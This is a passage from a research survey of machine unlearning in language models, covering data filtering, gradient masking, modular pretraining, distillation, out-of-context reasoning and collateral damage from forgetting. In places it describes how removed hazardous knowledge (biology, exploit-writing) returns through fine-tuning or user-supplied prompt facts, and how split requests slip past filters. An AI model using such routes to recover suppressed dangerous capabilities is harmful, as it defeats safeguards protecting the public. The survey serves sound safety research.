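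The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the remaining 81% success rate is far above the near-chance scores in *Deep Ignorance*.

One likely reason is that the two tests measure different things. The biology benchmark tests factual knowledge. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot measured whether its model could write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Writing an exploit draws on programming and debugging, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A model that can find and repair a flaw already has much of the skill it needs to attack one. This is Casper's hard case, because the model learned those skills from harmless code.

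The stage of training at which data is removed may also matter. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in post-training, the later stages that turn a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant. If so, the removal may have affected only those stages, and the new model could have kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered their data from the start of training.

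K3.1 Pro is also several hundred times larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and it may need far less explicit instruction to work out an attack. Moonshot's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. They come from a launch announcement, and K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor in much more than training data. Maier reports, for example, that K3.1 Pro received substantially more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, across hundreds of kinds of task.

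### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and the model learns from those as it does from any others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the unwanted text in the training data but controlling which weights it can change. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject and deletes that part after training.

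Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. Let $\theta_F$ be the reserved weights and $\theta_R$ all the others. The developer sorts the training examples into three groups:

- For examples labelled as unwanted, the model makes its prediction with all its weights, but training changes only $\theta_F$.
- For examples labelled as safe, the method sets $\theta_F$ to zero, so the model learns to manage without the reserved weights.
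- For unlabelled examples, training proceeds normally and can change every weight.

After training, the developer sets $\theta_F$ to zero for good.

The unlabelled examples matter most for the scope problem, because they can include unwanted text that nobody found. In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network.

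Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the labelled examples have taught the reserved weights some Spanish, the model relies on those weights for other Spanish text too, so training on that text mostly changes the same weights. A developer therefore does not need to label every example. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, although even the largest is tiny.

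Shilov and colleagues next tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared selective gradient masking with two data filters, one that removed only the biology articles and a wider one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At equal performance on general subjects, the masked model was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the model trained with the wider filter. It was as hard to retrain in biology as that model, and retraining it took seven times as many steps as retraining a model treated with RMU.

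This suggests that the method can separate biology from the medicine and chemistry articles it appears in, which a filter that accepts or rejects whole articles cannot do. But much of that biology was probably stated in the articles, which makes it observed information. The models were also too small to give meaningful results on a benchmark like Li and colleagues', so the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text.

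Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They gave each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own small module. A developer can switch modules on for trusted users and off for everyone else, so one training run replaces several runs on differently filtered data.

The researchers measured what a model had lost by comparing it with an ordinary model at earlier points in its training. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text about it as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. When they labelled only half of the data, their method scored 0.60 on the subjects it was meant to remove, while filtering scored 0.85. When they labelled every example, the two methods performed about equally well.

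The same measure shows how much a model can learn about a subject without reading about it. In a test on children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen a story about deadlines scored 0.65 on them. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models get most of their skill on any subject from general patterns of language. In their main experiment, which used larger models, the filtered versions fell further behind on the missing subjects. The researchers also warn that a clean separation may be impossible if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones.

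### Moving knowledge after training

Both of these methods have to be in place before training starts. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from already-trained models with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks, or experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

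REX adds eight new experts to every such layer. They start as copies of the experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for ordinary text. The developer then trains the model to steer dangerous text towards the new experts, while training the old ones on ordinary text without them. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to what is left.

On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mainly in biology and health subjects. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning, biology accuracy rose only to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% when RMU was used alone.

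The figure of 42.8% needs a qualification. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the removable experts still attached, so those experts took in much of the returning knowledge, and then deleted them. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version does not have those experts. Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the public version directly, which is closer to what such a person could do:

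| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After RMU as well | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After direct fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

On the first two models, fine-tuning brought accuracy back almost exactly to where it had been before RMU. This fits the idea that deleting the experts permanently removed some knowledge, while RMU mostly hid the rest. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so the models probably had not relearned the answers from it.

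REX also reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on the WMDP questions about cybersecurity from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to chance, so facts about cyberattacks seem no harder to suppress than facts about biology. This supports the explanation that Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro measured a skill, although Jin and colleagues did not test whether their edited models could still write exploits.

### Teaching a fresh model

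Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper copies of large models. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether a student would also learn information that remained in its teacher but no longer showed in the teacher's outputs.

The researchers first tested the best result that editing a model's outputs could achieve. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical. They also trained a model that started with random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way. When they later trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while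 the model that started with random weights was about as slow as the oracle. An experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern.

The bilingual model had kept something useful for Korean that its outputs did not show. This is a problem for benchmarks such as *TOFU*, because an edited model could match a retrained one perfectly on them and still keep traces of the target.

In practice no oracle exists, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the original model and used the result as the teacher, training a fresh student on its outputs. The students regained the unwanted ability much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students of poor teachers were less resistant to relearning. In the arithmetic test, RMU produced a teacher that got only 62% of additions and subtractions right and could still do some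 multiplication and division, and its student was less resistant than the others.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. With $\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$ for its weights and $N$ for random noise, the damaged model is

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

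At $\alpha=0$, the weights don't change. As $\alpha$ rises, the original weights shrink and noise replaces them, until only noise is left at $\alpha=1$. More damage makes the unwanted ability harder to recover but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest setting, the method, UNDO, was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining used and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It also made unlearning more robust on the WMDP benchmark.

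Distillation therefore does not meet the condition of working "without retraining". A fresh student is a newly trained model, and even UNDO saves only 20–40% of the compute needed for full retraining. Distillation does avoid the search through the original training data, since the student is trained on the unlearned teacher's outputs. If a developer was going to distil the model anyway, unlearning the teacher first would add little compute, although the original model would keep its traces of the information.

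A student can also learn whatever remains in its teacher's outputs. Suppose an edit stops a teacher from stating that Lucy will be in Washington, but its outputs still include John's Washington address and the fact that Lucy will visit him at home. The student may learn both facts and make the inference itself. Distillation can avoid passing on knowledge that is absent from the teacher's outputs, but it can't detect a conclusion that follows from them.

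### Costs and scope

| Method | Model size | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | A full training run, plus under 1% for the classifier |
| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | A full training run, plus 5–6% |
| Separate modules (Roland and colleagues) | up to 5 billion | About one full run for five versions, where filtering needs five runs |
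| UNDO (Lee and colleagues) | 100 million in the language test | 60–80% of a full run |
| REX (Jin and colleagues) | up to 35 billion | For biology, 210–270 million tokens of further training, then RMU |

REX requires by far the least training of any method for treating an existing model. Its further training used about one two-thousandth as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used to train their much smaller models. But its results depend more on RMU than the other methods' results do, and fine-tuning can undo RMU.

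Filtering and removable weights suit a developer who decides before training that a model should know little virology. They are much less suitable for requests from individuals, which arrive after training. Nobody can reserve weights for every person who might ask to be forgotten, and Roland and colleagues tested at most 20 removable categories. A developer who retrained the model for Lucy would still have to choose which supporting fact to leave out.

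Filtering may help more when the evidence has a single source. For the woman whose posts give away her home town, a developer could leave everything from her account out of the training data. That would not work in Bogen and colleagues' health example, where the evidence comes from other people's records.

Absorption makes an incomplete list of examples less of a problem, but only for text that the model processes much like the labelled examples. It can work for unlabelled Spanish text, for example, because that text resembles the labelled Spanish. A chemistry textbook has little in common with a weapons manual, so the model would probably store the textbook's chemistry in its ordinary weights and could still use it to work out what the manual contained.

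## Whether inferred information is stored in the model or worked out when asked

The strength of each of the four views about latent information depends on how a model makes its inferences. Concept erasure is best suited to conclusions that training has stored in the weights, and deep unlearning to those that the model works out from supporting facts when asked. Changing how the model trains can help in both cases if it keeps enough of the evidence out of the model. If the user supplies a missing fact in the prompt, the stronger view is that of Bogen and colleagues, who would rather control what a model outputs.

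### Conclusions that a model learns in training

The best-known evidence that training can store a conclusion in a model comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024), which tested whether a model could recover a censored fact from hints scattered across its training documents.

The researchers chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a meaningless name, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the distance and direction between each disguised city and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. The researchers did this ten times with different code names, wordings and orderings. Each run used 25,225 examples, or 5,045 per disguised city, and no example identified any of the five.

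Afterwards they asked questions such as which country City 50337 is in. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to choose a food eaten there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, the models gave the right answer a probability of 57%. The food question takes two steps, because the model has to identify the country first.

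A model might often say "Paris" whatever its training data contained, so the researchers computed a baseline. They shuffled the prompts and measured how often a model gave one city's correct answer when asked about a randomly chosen code name. On questions that asked for the city's name, a model that always named one of the five cities would have a baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned models consistently beat their baselines.

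In another task, as with the woman whose posts give away her home town, each observation means very little on its own. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the results of single coin flips, then tested whether the models could tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Telling them apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked for the probability of heads. But for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the researchers could work out which coin the model had trained on from the probabilities it gave to each option.

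These results alone do not show when the inference happened. A model might have memorised the distances and worked out the city from them while answering. Treutlein and colleagues think this unlikely because they also tested in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its prompt. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions with up to 200 relevant training examples in the prompt. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins, and did little or no better with 200 examples than with 10. A model that can't identify a city from distances in its prompt probably can't do so from distances it has to recall, so the fine-tuned models most likely learned the city's identity during training.

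This argument is an inference, and it is weaker for newer models. Fine-tuning used thousands of examples per city, far more than the prompt could hold. The model also had to answer without reasoning in writing about the examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 did better at in-context learning in the paper's preliminary tests. A model from 2026 might be able to identify the city from either fine-tuning or examples in its prompt.

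In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues looked inside a model for the stored conclusion. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In the function task, a model is given only inputs and outputs of a disguised function, such as $3x+2$, and must identify the function. Fine-tuning all the layers with LoRA failed on both tasks. Fine-tuning a single layer worked well for the function and to some extent for the city, if they chose the right layer.

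In the successful runs, fine-tuning in effect added a vector to the model's activations that pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the text. The researchers then trained a single vector instead and added it only where the code name appeared. With this vector, the model did at least as well on the test questions as it had after fine-tuning. They suggest that the model already had a representation of the real city, and that training steered the code name towards it.

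This is direct evidence for storage, and it gives some support to concept erasure, since a developer could in principle find such a vector and remove it. But a developer who knew the conclusion would still not know what the vector is. The learned vectors differed from one training run to the next, and they were very different from the obvious guess, which is the difference between the activations for the real city's name and those for the code name.

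Removing the vector would probably also make the model worse at predicting distances, since training presumably produced the vector because information about the city helps with those predictions. Wang, Engels and colleagues did not test whether removal has this effect. If it does, then in some cases the model stores the observations in the form of the conclusion, and a developer can't delete one without damaging the other.

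It is unclear how often this kind of learning happens outside experiments. Treutlein and colleagues found it unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and results varied with the wording of the prompt. They thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that stronger models store more conclusions. However, OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models differ.

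Later research has found that models can learn general traits not stated in their training data. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes several examples, including a model that was fine-tuned on insecure code and could then report that the code it writes is insecure. Another model, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to behave more generally as if it were living in the 19th century.

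Facts from one stage of training can also affect what a model learns at a later stage. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which, Axolotl, answers in words that begin with vowels. They then trained the model in stages on answers with more and more such words. These answers never mentioned Axolotl, so a developer who searched them for its name would find nothing to delete. The model adopted Axolotl's style more strongly than a model that had never seen the descriptions.

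### Combining facts without written reasoning

If the model did not store the conclusion during training, it has to combine the supporting facts when asked. A model that answers without first writing out its reasoning has to combine them within its layers.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, showed that even a small model can learn to work out an answer by combining facts. They trained a GPT-2-type model from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combine these facts, such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" They then tested it on new combinations. With enough training, it answered questions of two, three and four steps almost perfectly.

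The model learned to answer two-step questions from 20,000 training examples, but it needed ten times as many for three-step questions and a hundred times as many for four-step questions. The researchers traced how it answered four-step questions and found that it identified each intermediate person in turn, at successively deeper layers. It had never seen the test questions, so it could not have memorised their answers. To stop such an inference, a developer would have to remove one of the facts or disrupt the process of looking them up.

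A model may not be able to combine facts about everyone it has read about. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training data also included text that combined facts, for example by stating the birthday of a person's friend. The models learned to answer new two-step questions about these people, with up to 76% accuracy for GPT-2. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1–2%, even though the models could recall up to 97% of the individual facts. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

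Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning are also harder to combine. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) reports that models including GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts learned this way, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. Even putting the facts in the prompt may not help a smaller model much. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a simple two-step puzzle about birth years with three possible answers. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, solved it only about half the time, and less often when the prompt also contained unrelated text.

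Tests on larger models suggest that leaving a supporting fact in a model may do more harm than these results imply. In January 2026, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions that join well-known but unrelated facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

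| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more computation before they answered. Without these numbers, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's written reasoning, so he used a workaround. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that this had greatly inflated Gemini's scores. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

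Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to appear together in training data, so Gemini's success is hard to explain by the kind of associations that Karmim and colleagues describe. The largest models seem to have a more general ability to combine facts. That ability may still be limited, because most of his questions link facts through a number or a year, and these appear in many contexts in training data.

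Benchmarks such as *TOFU* and EDU-RELAT use fine-tuning to teach models invented facts, and facts learned this way are the hardest for models to combine. A model may fail to infer the target fact from the supporting facts that remain, even though it would succeed with facts learned in its original training. The tests may therefore underestimate how much a large model could infer about a real person. This conclusion draws on separate experiments, none of which compared the two kinds of fact after unlearning.

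A model can also state one version of a fact and reason with another. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned models on false facts, such as a new country of citizenship for a person. The models gave the new fact 97–100% of the time when asked for it directly. But when asked for the head of state of that person's country, they often answered for the old country or just named the new country. On questions of this type, Qwen2.5-7B scored 30% after fine-tuning, compared with 54% on the same questions about its original facts.

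Shi traced the failure to the model's middle layers, where the model works out which country the question refers to. After fine-tuning, the activations there were closer to the new country than to the old one for only 38% of the questions. When Shi replaced those activations with the original model's representation of the new country, accuracy roughly doubled. The model could still take the second step, but fine-tuning had not changed the fact it used for that step.

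Shi studied how to add facts, but unlearning by fine-tuning could fail in the same way. A developer might train a model until it no longer gives John's address when asked, while its middle layers still link John to Washington and use that link to answer a question about Lucy. DUMIC, which removes a minimum cut of supporting facts, checks its results by asking about those facts directly, so it could miss the remaining link. Testing whether this happens after unlearning would require a separate experiment.

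Some researchers are trying to make models better at combining facts. Shi proposes a training method that also writes new facts into the middle layers, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a looped design that aligns how different layers represent information. If developers adopt such methods, supporting facts left in a model will pose a greater risk.

### Reasoning that a model writes before it answers

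Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes combining facts much easier. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions correctly when it could reason in writing. If an edit stopped such a model from saying where Lucy will be but left intact the facts about her visit and John's address, the model could probably write down both facts and reach the conclusion again.

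Researchers have used R-TOFU, a version of *TOFU* for reasoning models, to measure a simpler problem, in which the forgotten facts themselves reappear in the written reasoning. In one example, a model that was meant to have forgotten the invented author Kalkidan Abera wrote in its reasoning that she is Ethiopian, then gave the title of one of her books.

*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scored answers and reasoning separately. The table gives its results for forgetting 5% of the authors with an 8-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better, and the last column measures whether the response is coherent and free of made-up facts.

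| Method | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Quality of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| R²MU | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| GUARD | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

R²MU adapts RMU to reasoning models by scrambling their activations while they reason about the material to be forgotten. The treated model forgets almost everything on the list, but mostly because it stops producing readable text. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) found that the model's reasoning collapsed on at least 95% of the questions about forgotten authors, often into endless repetition.

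GUARD starts from the model's own reasoning about an author it is meant to forget. Another language model rewrites that reasoning to sound uncertain and end in a refusal, and the developer trains the original model on the result. The training has to cover both the reasoning and the answer. Yan and colleagues report that the score for forgetting in the reasoning fell to 0.14 when they trained on the answers alone, and the score for answers fell to 0.36 when they trained on the reasoning alone. (A table in their paper labels these two results the other way round.) Because GUARD teaches a model to decline, it is a form of output suppression, even though it changes the weights.

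REDaCT does not change the model's weights. A small classifier checks each sentence of the model's reasoning for leaks of forgotten information. When it finds one, REDaCT deletes everything from that sentence onwards and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards a refusal. No forgotten fact appeared in the final answers, and the reasoning scored at least 0.977 out of 1 for forgetting. But in a test with 400 questions about forgotten authors, the classifier found a leak in the model's first attempt every time, so the model still had the information and REDaCT only kept it from the user.

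Maccoby and Wang also tried indirect questions, each covering about three of the original ones. REDaCT again kept every forgotten fact out of the answers. These questions asked for facts on the forget list, which the classifier had learned to detect. In Lucy's case, the reasoning might mention her visit in one sentence and John's address several sentences later, and neither sentence would be a leak on its own. Maccoby and Wang acknowledge that leaks spread over several sentences may be harder to locate.

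A filter on written reasoning can catch an inference while the model is making it, but only if the model writes the inference down. Gemini's score of 60% on two-step questions suggests that strong models can now make many simple inferences without writing them down, and a filter would then have only the final answer to check.

### Facts that the user supplies

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using forgotten knowledge, because a user can supply that knowledge again in the prompt. The paper deals with keeping models from producing forbidden material and does not address privacy.

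They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from them. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer makes a model forget tigers completely. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can describe a big, striped cat and ask about that. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after unlearning and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, their claim is that some prompt gives

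$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt}+\hat{X})\approx M(\hat{X}).$$

Exact unlearning does not stop a model from working out information when asked. A model that never saw the word "bomb" in training could still work out how to make one if a user described a substance with the right properties and the model knew enough chemistry. No unlearning method can remove more knowledge than leaving the data out of training would, so Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will also need filters.

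The paper reports no experiments, and how much its argument matters depends on what the user has to supply. In the bomb example, the user describes what a bomb does, which anyone can do, and the model derives the difficult part, the recipe, from chemistry the developer left in. If the recipe depended on a rare fact that the developer had removed and the model could not derive, the user would have to find that fact elsewhere. Unlearning would then have made the task harder, though not impossible.

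O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use a paper's abstract when it was in the prompt. Imran and colleagues showed that a user does not have to state the missing fact. One of their invented chatbots, Pangolin, always answers in German. After training on descriptions of the chatbots, GPT-4o was more likely to give its own name as Pangolin when the prompt contained earlier answers in German. A filter that searched the prompt for Pangolin's name or description would have found neither. But the effect was clear for only one of the three chatbots. GPT-4o became less likely to call itself Axolotl, another of the chatbots, after seeing answers full of words that begin with vowels.

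Models also have trouble with ideas that are completely new to them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models may encode a new meaning defined in the prompt without being able to use it, and that even the best reasoning models tested could not reliably use new patterns. A tiger is an easier case, because the user can define it with words the model already understands. Models can also do well when the prompt states every relevant fact. When Greenblatt put tables of the facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly without written reasoning. He notes that this required only matching text, not knowledge.

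Stronger reasoning will probably make this problem worse, because a model that can derive more from what it retains needs less help from the user. None of these experiments measured how much help a 2026 model needs from the user after unlearning. Filters can also fail, because a user can split a forbidden request into several harmless-looking ones. Shumailov and colleagues add that a refusal can be informative. If a model declines to explain how to make a particular chemical, a malicious user learns that the chemical may be worth pursuing.

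## Whether supporting knowledge can be removed without wider damage

Large models can often combine facts on their own, so a supporting fact left in the weights may let the model infer a forgotten conclusion again. Deep unlearning therefore adds the supporting facts to the forget set, which assumes that a developer can separate them from knowledge that people still want. Bogen and colleagues doubt that this separation is possible for most concepts and abilities, since harmless material such as school chemistry also supports dangerous conclusions.

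Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the loss that removing a fact always causes with the damage done by an imprecise method. Suppose a model has learned John's address in Washington and that Lucy will visit him. If a developer removes the address so that the model can't infer that Lucy will be in Washington, the model also can't tell John's friends where to send a birthday card. Any method would cause this loss, because both uses depend on the same fact. The developer could remove Lucy's visit instead, but has to remove one of the two facts. If the edit also makes the model forget other people's addresses, a better method might avoid that damage.

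By this standard, the damage Wu and colleagues measured in their invented family was avoidable, because their accuracy figure counts only facts that a model could keep without allowing the deduction. The same is true of the losses in DUMIC's local utility.

### The loss that removal must cause

Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, calculated the unavoidable loss for a simple case. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of the unwanted data, $p_2$ that of the data worth keeping, and $p$ that of the dataset after editing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. Removal is then $\alpha=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p)$, which should be large, and damage is $\varepsilon=\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|p)$, which should be small. If all three distributions are bell curves of the same width and $K=\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|p_2)$,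 the least possible damage is

$$\varepsilon=\left(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{K}\right)^2\quad\text{for }\alpha\ge K.$$

Suppose $K=4$. A developer can reach $\alpha=4$ with no damage by making the edited data match $p_2$ exactly. Reaching $\alpha=9$ causes damage of at least 1, and reaching $\alpha=16$ causes damage of at least 4. If the unwanted data resemble the rest more closely, so that $K=1$, the minimum damage at $\alpha=9$ rises from 1 to 4.

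Exact unlearning is the point where damage is still zero, since the model trains only on the wanted data. Latent information is whatever someone can still infer at that point. In this simple setting, removing any more of it means distorting the wanted data. The formula does not give the size of $K$ for, say, chemical weapons and school chemistry.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines how much other information a model's internal representations can keep once a concept has been completely erased. In a controlled test, *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) made one useful quantity increasingly dependent on the concept to be erased. As the dependence grew, the representation lost more of that quantity but kept the independent ones almost perfectly. Mild dependence caused little loss. The unavoidable loss can therefore be partial, depending on how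 much of the useful knowledge relies on the erased concept.

### How damage changes with distance

Most benchmarks test the forgotten subject and then general knowledge, and miss the subjects in between. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, set out to measure those. Let $\theta$ be the original model, $\theta'$ the unlearned one, and $U(\theta,c)$ a model's score on questions about a concept $c$. The knowledge-delta is the score that the model lost:

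$$\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c).$$

A semantic distance $d(c,c')$ is any number that is small for closely related concepts and large for unrelated ones. The ripple effect of unlearning $c$ is the average knowledge-delta at each distance $x$:

$$R_c(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(c')\mid d(c,c')=x\big].$$

If accuracy on topics at a certain distance falls from 75% to 60% on average, the curve stands at 15 points there.

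To build the benchmark, the researchers took 584 topics from Li and colleagues' biology questions and retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions about these articles. For the influenza B virus, influenza A is among the nearest articles, rhinovirus ranks between 50th and 100th, and herd immunity ranks between 250th and 500th. Some of the rankings are odd, such as a music album and the blood orange appearing near the herbicide Agent Orange. But when people compared a very close topic with a distant one, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time.

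Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered further away, smoothly in the case of ELM. Gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to withstand later fine-tuning, caused steep losses at every distance. ELM produced nearly the same curve on three other models, as did RMU on the one other model they tried it on. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

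Those of these methods that forgot more near the target also tended to do more damage far from it. If one method does more damage than another in removing the same subject from the same model, some of that damage may be avoidable, but the difference may also come from how much each method forgot.

Every method had more effect on the original weapons questions than on closely related ones, a difference Rinberg and colleagues call the "bomb-next-door" gap. They think current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept largely intact. That would make forgetting less likely to spread to the supporting facts, many of which probably lie close to the target. However, the gap is much smaller when they measure distance by the similarity score instead of by an article's place in the list.

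They suggest that a good curve should be high near the target and low far from it, but decline to say what shape it should have in between. For latent information, even an ideal-looking curve would not be enough, because the ranking reflects similarity between articles, not whether one fact implies another. An article on basic chemical reactions may be far from one on a toxin and still help someone derive its formula, while an article on the toxin's history may be close and no help. A developer wants to remove the knowledge in the first article and keep the knowledge in the second. Averaging over everything at the same distance also hides whether the model lost a few crucial facts or a little of everything.

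Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, 2026) found a similar decline with distance using ordinary Wikipedia text. They made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, drawn from ten subjects. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A ratio of 2 means that perplexity doubled after unlearning.

| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
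|---|---|---|---|
| The forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Few passages about other subjects could have supported the forgotten ones, so most of the damage in the last row was probably avoidable. NPO did much less damage but also made the model forget much less.

Su and colleagues could predict much of the damage before unlearning by comparing the forget set with the text at risk. For gradient ascent on the Llama model, their best predictor explained 82% of the variation in damage relative to the amount forgotten. This was measured on subjects left out of the predictor's training. Closeness in meaning between the forget set and the text at risk was one of the strongest signals. A developer choosing which supporting fact to remove could use such a predictor to compare the options.

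General benchmarks may miss this damage. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge of adjacent subjects deteriorated significantly as its harmful output fell towards zero, while its score on a standard conversation test stayed fairly stable.

### Forgetting that follows gradients

For personal data, closeness in meaning may be a poor guide to what else a model will forget. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PrivUn* that the spread of forgetting from one personal detail to another depended on how training on those details changes the weights, not on relationships that a person could see in a graph.

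Their measure is gradient similarity. Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the model's prediction error on record $i$. Its gradient, $g_i=\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta)$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that error fastest. The similarity between two records is the dot product $g_i\cdot g_j$. If a developer takes one small step of gradient ascent on record $j$, of size $\eta$, the weights change by $\eta g_j$ and the error on record $i$ changes by approximately

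$$L_i(\theta+\eta g_j)-L_i(\theta)\approx \eta\,g_i\cdot g_j.$$

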